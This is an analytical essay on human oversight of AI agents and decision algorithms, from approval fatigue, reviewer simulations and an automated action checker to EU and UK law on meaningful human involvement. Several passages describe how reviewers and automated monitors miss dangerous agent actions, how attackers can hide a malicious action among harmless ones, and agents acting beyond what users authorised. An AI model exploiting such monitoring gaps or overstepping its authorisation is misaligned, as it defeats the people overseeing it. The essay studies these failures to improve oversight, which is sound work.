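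The rise in interruptions is only moderate support for this view. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. More than 90% of experienced users' turns had no interruption, and the data don't show whether users were watching closely during those turns or were away.

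Wu and colleagues' survey fits the less reassuring interpretation better. The researchers found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy used more safeguards, as we would expect if they were replacing approval with other kinds of oversight. These developers also tended to approve more actions without looking closely.

Human involvement may have been lower on complex tasks (67%) than on simple ones (87%) simply because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Even so, that does not make complex tasks any safer. Claude Code made up for some of the difference by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model estimated both percentages and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

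Watching a system cannot replace approving its irreversible actions in advance, because interrupting it does not help once it has deleted the only copy of a database. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible.

### When more review makes a system less safe

The threshold rule described earlier treats h, the reviewers' error rate, as fixed. If h rises with the number of cases they see, each extra case also makes them less accurate on the others. Suppose reviewers have 2,000 cases and get 4% wrong, which is 80 errors. The organisation then sends them 100 more cases, on each of which the system has a 10% chance of error, and the added work raises the reviewers' error rate to 4.5%. They now make 94.5 errors, 14.5 more than before. The system would have made ten errors on the new cases, so sending them to reviewers adds 4.5 errors overall, even though the reviewers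 are more accurate than the system on those cases.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewer fatigue using 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. Its catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With the limit set at 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42% got through when it saw only the 64% that software rated riskiest. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and are not findings about real people. Anthropic's testers were much less reliable than this reviewer even when fresh, but their catch rate also fell steeply.

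Their figures give a simpler illustration. If a short queue holds 90% of the dangerous actions and a fresh reviewer catches 17% of those, the reviewer stops 15.3% of all dangerous actions (0.90 × 0.17). A tired reviewer working through a full queue, which holds all the dangerous actions, stops only 5%. At these rates, the short queue would give a slightly better result even if it held only 30% of the dangerous actions (0.30 × 0.17 = 5.1%). This comparison slightly understates how many the full queue's reviewer would catch, because that reviewer is also fresh for the first few prompts.

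But even with the short queue, almost 85% of the dangerous actions still go through, and the software had correctly flagged most of them. Blocking everything in the queue would stop 90% of the dangerous actions. The remaining reason to ask a person is that the queue also contains harmless actions, which someone may need to release.

An attacker can exploit the same limit by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, software that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let such attacks succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Software that sent 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. An organisation that responds to an incident by asking for more approvals may therefore make the next attack easier.

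### Loss of skill

Loss of skill can last longer than fatigue, which passes with rest. Bainbridge expected operators who seldom take over to lose skill. The most debated recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

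Other changes may explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani said that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. Allan Tucker noted that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study.

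Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, preferred to call the effect "skill reallocation". They argued that when software reliably finds growths, doctors practise finding them less and may put more effort into other parts of the procedure, such as examining the whole bowel. They considered this harmful only if doctors can no longer manage when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

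A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the trial could have missed a modest effect because some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period.

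The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Doctors who are used to waiting for the software to mark the screen may search less thoroughly when it is off, and recover once they stop using it altogether. Missing a growth is still just as dangerous for the patient, whether the cause is habit or lack of skill.

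Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an AI agent erodes the abilities that supervision requires, because people who only check work get less practice at gathering evidence and considering alternatives. Newcomers may never develop these skills. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on users' approval, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to approve without thinking.

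This is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as medicine and essay writing, or from programmers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often several steps into a plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The experienced users of Claude Code had at least changed how they supervised it.

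### Fewer requests and better ones

The obvious remedy for too many prompts is to send fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

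| Who decided what to ask | Average prompts | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An automated check chose which actions to ask about | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

The check picked ten actions, including all seven unauthorised ones. People in that group therefore saw far fewer prompts about harmless actions, but they blocked no more of the unauthorised ones. The group that set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about unauthorised actions, they approved two thirds.

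Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue. It does show that people approve unwanted actions for other reasons. Many may have found the extra help useful, since 88% of those who approved every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Reducing the number of prompts can only prevent mistakes caused by having too many.

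When asked to approve a plan instead of a command, most users can tell whether it matches what they wanted, even if they cannot work out what a long command does. The 39% rejection rate suggests that they do make this judgment. But an agent can depart from an approved plan, and a sensible plan may involve a dangerous step that it does not spell out. Plan review is therefore suited to checking the purpose of the work, but individual actions still need some other check.

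Another option, recommended by Mitchell and colleagues, is to let the agent finish a piece of work and then show all the changes together. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such lists of changes were less likely to approve several types of risky action, including destructive commands, without a close look. Reviewing changes afterwards works only if the user can reverse them. When developers were asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers mentioned limiting what agents can do or making their actions easy to observe or undo.

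### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI, but they cite no trial of these with people supervising agents. In Anthropic's experiment, keeping every tester as fresh as those early in a session would have raised the overall catch rate from 13.6% to about 17%, which suggests that rest could help only a little in similar cases. Rotation makes more sense for reviewers who start out accurate and get worse, such as a benefits officer with a long queue of difficult files.

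Practice without AI has a stronger rationale, because an organisation needs people who can do the work when the software fails. But after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it (648 of 1,382), and their detection rate in those examinations fell. If the fall was real, ordinary unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest measuring performance with and without AI separately, which would at least show whether the practice is working. The organisation also has to accept slower work during practice or, where AI improves results, worse results.

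### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure its reviewers' attention by adding known errors to the work they review and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries. The experiments on automation bias used the same method, and Anthropic used it with its testers.

Planted errors may also improve attention by making errors less rare. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, several attempts to make people more alert to rare targets failed, but short retraining periods worked. In these periods, targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. Their improvement carried over to later periods with rare targets and no feedback. This suggests that organisations should tell reviewers promptly about the planted errors they miss, and not just record them for an annual appraisal. They should also count how many correct outputs reviewers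 reject, since more alert reviewers will probably reject more of them.

A handful of planted cases is too few to measure an individual reviewer's performance precisely. A reviewer who catches three out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Pooling results across a team gives a useful estimate much sooner. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may then concentrate on spotting tests.

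### An automated first reviewer

Since people miss so many dangerous commands, several companies now have software check an agent's actions first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that skips the check for edits within the project folder and for actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. A model assesses most of the rest. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that they cannot persuade it to approve an action.

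If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, another programming tool, has a similar arrangement. Its check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of conversations in that mode interrupt the user at least once.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes. Anthropic wrote that auto mode should not replace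 careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action.

At these rates, if ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would act as a first reviewer and block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see 48 instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The research on rare targets suggests that people would catch more under these conditions, although Yan's participants did not.

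The other two dangerous actions go ahead without anyone seeing them. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. His example is a software package whose instructions have the agent download some files before running its tests. The download tool could itself be malicious, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

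Bringing back the old prompts would not help much with such cases, since Anthropic's testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Restricting what the agent can reach, for example by denying it access to the live database, limits the damage without relying on anyone to recognise the danger. Willison says he is working on ways to do this.

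## What makes human involvement meaningful, in practice and in law

Rest, practice and deliberately planted errors can help reviewers notice mistakes, but noticing them does no good if reviewers cannot change the outcome. Many organisations formally give staff the final decision but withhold something they need to make it. Meaningful involvement requires relevant information, time, competence, authority, and independence from anyone who gains when the reviewer agrees with the software.

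### Five officers and one claim

Suppose a woman claims a hardship payment from a public agency. An outside company's software, trained on past claims, scores her claim and recommends refusal because €900 reached her bank account last month. The money was a deposit returned by her former landlord, and she has uploaded a letter from the landlord explaining this. The scheme does not count returned deposits as income. An officer must confirm or change every recommendation. Five officers could each confirm the wrong refusal because each lacks one thing needed to correct it.

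An officer who sees the score and the bank entry, but not the letter stored in another system, lacks the relevant information. Even if the officer is patient, expert and free to disagree with the score, they have no reason to do so.

An officer can open the letter on page 26 of the file but lacks the time to read it. The agency expects 100 decisions in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves four and a half minutes for each.

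An officer who lacks competence reads the letter without knowing that returned deposits are exempt, or that the software treats every incoming payment as income. A general course on AI risks would not teach either fact.

An officer without authority may know that a refusal is wrong but can only confirm it or refer it to a manager, who sends such files back. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out that authority can be missing even where the software has an override button, because staff may fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. Its example of powerless oversight is the use of an algorithm by Ofqual, the exams regulator, to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

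An officer can meet every other condition for meaningful review and still lack independence. For example, the officer may work for a contractor that the agency pays for each file closed without a change. Correcting a refusal then costs the contractor money, and the claimant has no way of knowing this.

Each of the five officers needs a different remedy: the letter on the screen, fewer files, better training, the power to decide, or a different contract. An agency that responds to every bad review with more training would help only one of them.

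Even an officer who meets all five conditions may follow a wrong recommendation, as the experiments on automation bias showed. The EDPS therefore sets a stricter test: oversight is meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. An agency can check the five conditions before it starts using the software, but it has to look at results to tell whether the stricter test is met.

### What an override rate can prove

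The result that agencies most often have to hand is the override rate, because the software records it automatically. A low rate fits both an accurate system and an inattentive reviewer. In each of these invented cases, officers review 10,000 recommendations and override 100 of them:

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors that officers correct | Errors that officers introduce | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
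| Accurate system, attentive officers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Weak system, inattentive officers | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 920 |
| Weak system, officers who override at random | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1,080 |

The override rate is 1% every time, while the number of errors left differs by a factor of more than 50.

If an agency knows how often the system is wrong, it can use the override rate to calculate the largest share of errors its officers could be catching. Officers must override a recommendation to correct it, so the share they catch is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If an independent check finds that 10% of recommendations are wrong and officers override 1%, they are catching at most one error in ten. The agency can estimate the error rate by having other staff decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendations, or it can plant known errors and measure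 the catch rate directly.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that it may come from a badly calibrated system, a task that is too complex, poor training or a confusing screen. Reviewers may also be making good recommendations worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An agency should therefore count overrides separately by direction and by group, since an overall rate would hide both patterns.

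According to a study that Green cites, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. This is a rare case in which reviewers' judgments can be compared with the truth. The police rejected some matches, so their override rate was well above zero, but they still trusted the system far too much.

Some regulators have warned that if staff agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions may count as fully automated. A high agreement rate is a sensible reason to investigate, but a target for how often staff should disagree would be harmful. Staff could meet it by overriding correct recommendations, and an accurate system would look worse than an inaccurate one.

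### How Polish clerks used their power to disagree

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. The fullest official account is in a judgment by Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018). Software filled in eight of the 24 answers from the person's registration, and a clerk entered the rest during an interview. The software then gave each answer up to eight points and combined the points into two measures, distance from the labour market and readiness to work. About 70% of people were placed in profile II, which had the widest range of help, and about 30% in profile III. In practice, job centres offered people in profile III very little, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

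The score was not binding. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a clerk could choose another profile but had to enter a detailed justification, and the software recorded the change. Early statistics put such changes at just under 1%, and *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts them below 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. It also reports that they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change, which limited their authority to make one.

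These percentages need some care because, as the Trybunał Konstytucyjny noted, nobody had complete, current figures. The tribunal relied on a 2015 survey of 35 job centres by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Clerks in some centres changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while clerks in others almost never did, or did so only if the unemployed person asked in writing. Centres with similar numbers of unemployed people differed markedly, which suggests that local practice mattered as well as the cases themselves. A national override rate hides these differences. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, identifies four influences on how clerks supervised it: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

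The override rate also leaves out what clerks did before the software calculated anything. People answered the interview questions freely, and the clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 options. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks sometimes chose options to steer the result. These clerks got the profile they wanted without writing a justification, and the records showed that they had agreed with the computer. The override rate therefore understates clerks' influence, but nobody could check how they used it.

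The Polish figures can't be turned into a catch rate because nobody had established which profile was right for each person. Internal ministry documents show that officials had adjusted the scoring to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. They later changed this to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. The ministry based the cut-offs on how it wanted to distribute help, not on measuring what people needed.

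Still, confidence in the system is unlikely to be the main reason clerks so rarely changed its results. When the ministry surveyed job centres, almost 45% of respondents said profiling did not help them direct support better, and almost 35% found it useful.

The constitutional court held unanimously that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the system could use, instead of leaving this to a minister. It gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed. It also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The court did not rule on whether clerks deferred too much. The system would have failed even if clerks had been attentive, and could have survived with inattentive clerks if parliament had listed the data in the statute.

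### A button to accept and a form to reject

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends what caseworkers should do next, including in cases where the government may remove someone from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training manuals through freedom of information requests. The *Guardian* reported in November 2024 that, under the manuals, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation about removal must write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons. To accept it, the caseworker clicks a button and confirms that other Home Office records are up to date, but does not have to give an explanation.

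The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based way of organising work, and said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits. The manuals describe the form but not how caseworkers use it, so they don't show whether this review happens. They do show that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one. Suppose accepting takes five seconds and rejecting takes five minutes. A caseworker who doubts ten recommendations in a day would then need about 50 extra minutes to reject them. The large annotation experiment described earlier found that people let more errors through under much the same condition.

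Requiring an explanation lets a supervisor see why someone departed from the usual outcome, and it discourages officials from acting on prejudice. The Dutch official who judged a student by his car might have hesitated to put that in writing. But officials have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, although accepting a wrong recommendation to remove someone can do more harm than rejecting a right one. The Home Office could ask for one line in either case, naming the deciding evidence. If that took too long, it could ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

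### Tracking, tracing and taking the blame

The word "meaningful" entered this debate from weapons policy. In 2013 the British arms-control group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over attacks, because a person can have a formal role but little real control, like the C-RAM operators who have half a second to use their veto. Governments took up the phrase at United Nations talks in Geneva the next year. Its vagueness probably helped, because states that disagreed about particular weapons could all support it, but they have never agreed on what it requires.

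Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

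The software in the hardship case fails to track the reason the scheme counts income, which is that income shows whether people can support themselves. A returned deposit does not show this. Programming the exemption into the software would help it track this reason even with no officer in the loop, whereas an officer who cannot see the letter adds nothing. Control in this sense therefore differs from having a person present. Tracing fails if the supplier understands only the software, the managers understand only the scheme, and the officer who confirms the refusal understands neither.

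These conditions are harder to apply when people have conflicting reasons. A ministry may want to spend less while the law is meant to relieve hardship, and software that refused every doubtful claim would track the ministry's reason very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven limit the tracking condition to relevant moral reasons, but somebody still has to decide which reasons those are.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how, when control is missing, the nearest person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This person is a moral crumple zone, who protects the technology and the organisation that chose it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Their signature on the file does not by itself satisfy the tracing condition, which requires understanding.

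Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies that helped produce the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The investigators had done poor work. But the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it. They should have expected wrong matches often and planned for officers believing them.

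The same arrangement lets an organisation take credit for a system's accuracy and point to human review whenever someone questions it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered criticism by calling it a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

### When a human takes a decision outside Article 22

The best-known European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention,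 give their side and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to take a decision outside the article, an organisation could avoid it by having somebody click a button. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities rules out the crudest form of this evasion. It requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to be carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

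In the hardship case, the officer who cannot see the letter and the one who cannot change the refusal would both fail this test. The woman could argue that software had refused her claim, and the agency would need a law allowing software to refuse claims. If the officer's review was meaningful, Article 22 would not apply, even if the officer made a mistake. She could still use the ordinary appeal and her other data protection rights, such as the right to correct inaccurate data.

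The guidance does not specify how much time is enough, and it does not directly address reviewers whose employer profits when they agree with the system. Both rushed reviews and the influence of an employer's financial interest are hard to prove from outside. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, rather than argue about each review. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The presumption is practical advice about designing oversight, which the EDPS does not present as an interpretation of the law.

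### When the score is the decision

Splitting a decision between two organisations creates another way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to lenders. A woman refused by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and SCHUFA replied that the lender made the decision. If that were right, the lender could say that a person had decided, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the applicant could not find out from either how the score was calculated.

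In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The company that scores the hardship claim could be in SCHUFA's position. The judgment concerned contracts, so applying it to a public benefit would extend it, but the reasoning fits. The company would then have to justify its own scoring under Article 22 and give the woman meaningful information about the logic involved. She would have to show that the agency gave the score a decisive role, but not that the officer was careless.

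An override rate is useful evidence of how much an agency relies on a score, but it cannot show whether reviewers judge well. If officers refuse 98% of claims with a low score, the agency probably does draw strongly on the score. But conscientious officers working with an accurate score would produce the same figure. The judgment does not explain how to distinguish these cases, so an agency that wants to rely on its officers' independence would need evidence of how they reach their decisions.

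### What Uber had to prove

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud after its software flagged them, and courts in Amsterdam considered whether its staff had been meaningfully involved. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

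In a related case, Ola, another ride-hailing company, deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips that its system classified as invalid. The district court treated these deductions as automated decisions because no person was involved in them. This case was the easier of the two because the court had no human review to assess.

The Uber ruling matters for the hardship claim because the agency would have to show what its officer actually did. A policy requiring two officers to agree would not be enough, since both could accept a recommendation without checking it. More convincing evidence would include the officers' training, the documents they could see, the time they had, past cases in which they had changed the outcome, and whether anyone had asked the woman about the €900, which would also have been the quickest way to get the decision right.

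### Britain's version of the test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A minister can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

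The Act writes the idea of meaningful involvement into law but also makes it less important. Organisations can now automate many significant decisions that previously had to fit one of three exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. An organisation therefore has less to gain from adding a token reviewer, because it can often admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards instead. But more people then have to complain before a person looks properly at their case.

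In 2020 guidance quoted by Green, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, says that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The ICO also expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors.

If the hardship claim arose in Britain, an officer who never saw the letter would struggle to meet that standard. The agency would then have to tell the woman that software had decided her case, let her explain the deposit and have a person reconsider the decision. The Home Office's form is harder to judge, because a caseworker may study a file carefully before clicking "accept". The difference in effort suggests that caseworkers' involvement may be shallow, but a court would also want to know what they read and how often they reject the software's recommendations.

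### The AI Act's duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems in advance according to their risk, whereas Article 22 applies depending on whether a particular decision had enough human involvement. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

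Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support, which presumably includes time. Neither article mentions independence from those who profit when overseers agree with the system.

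Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider when it should fall on the deployer instead of, or as well as, the provider. The bias occurs at the deployer's office, where managers set the workload and decide what happens to staff who disagree. Awareness is also a modest aim, because instructions and training have not prevented automation bias in experiments. Enforcement would be difficult, because proving that an overseer was biased usually requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

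Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards being developed under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should answer for the results. A standard could, for example, require testing overseers with planted errors, which would measure what they do, not just what they know about.

For the hardship claim, the company would have to tell the agency if its software treats all incoming payments as income, and build a screen on which the officer can disagree. The agency would have to appoint someone who knows the scheme and can change the outcome. Before using the system, it would also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for oversight and complaints. The Act entitles the woman to an explanation of the system's role in the refusal, but none of these duties gives her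 a right to have an officer reverse it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under an amendment agreed that year, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until they apply, the woman would have to rely mainly on data protection law and the ordinary right to appeal.

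The Act might not have covered the Polish system, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, and the Polish system used a simple scoring formula of that kind. A clerk can defer to a points table as easily as to a neural network, so the Act's scope does not closely match the risk of deference. Article 22 applies to both kinds of system.

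### Green's case against oversight duties

All of these laws are based on the assumption that a properly equipped person can oversee an algorithm. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms and argues that this assumption is mostly false. Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement without defining it precisely.

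Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Green cites experiments on automation bias and explanations like those described earlier, as well as evidence that staff who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Green also repeats Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check a system that an organisation bought because it outperforms them.

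Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with those problems. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it needs to be good enough to do so. If an algorithm is so unreliable that staff must keep correcting it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

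Green proposes institutional oversight instead, which moves the main decision from the officer to the agency and the public. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
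|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people and software to work together would have to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. It would test the combination first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could start. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

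The hardship software would probably not have passed. A trial with 200 past claims, some of them containing returned deposits, would have shown the agency, before it refused anyone, that the software misread those deposits and whether officers noticed.

### Replies to Green

The evidence about human reviewers is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. Green acknowledges the good results of the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had information that the score lacked and the authority to use it. The Polish clerks were short of time and feared their supervisors, so their low override rate is weak evidence of what people could do under better conditions. *How Context Matters* shows that oversight depends on policy and organisation, which an agency can change, as well as on the limits of human thinking. Green agrees that better design may help and that nobody yet knows how much.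 But Green would require the agency to prove that it helps first, which seems fair when the agency relies on its reviewers to justify the system.

Other scholars reply that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists others, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects and slowing down a process that moves too fast. The woman who claimed the hardship payment may want someone to listen to her even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for letting her talk to an officer, but not for a hidden reviewer who has four and a half minutes and never speaks to her. An agency that keeps people for the sake of dignity should say so rather than claim that they make the system accurate.

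People may also be needed because the software predicts the wrong thing, even if its predictions are accurate. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, considers an algorithm that assigns jobseekers to programmes according to their risk of staying unemployed. The jobseekers at highest risk are not necessarily those a programme helps most, so even perfect predictions may not produce the best assignments. A caseworker could in principle do better by judging who would benefit. Green's table allows for this, since it leaves decisions that balance several aims mainly to people. Because risk and benefit can differ, an experiment has to measure whether people got useful help, not just whether caseworkers agreed with a risk score.

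Institutions may not oversee algorithms any better than individuals do. Council members may know less about the software than the officers who use it, and an agency that wants approval will write a favourable report. Public review also takes time, and meanwhile the old system keeps deciding people's cases. Unaided officials make errors too, but Green's procedure puts a heavier burden of proof on the algorithm than on them.

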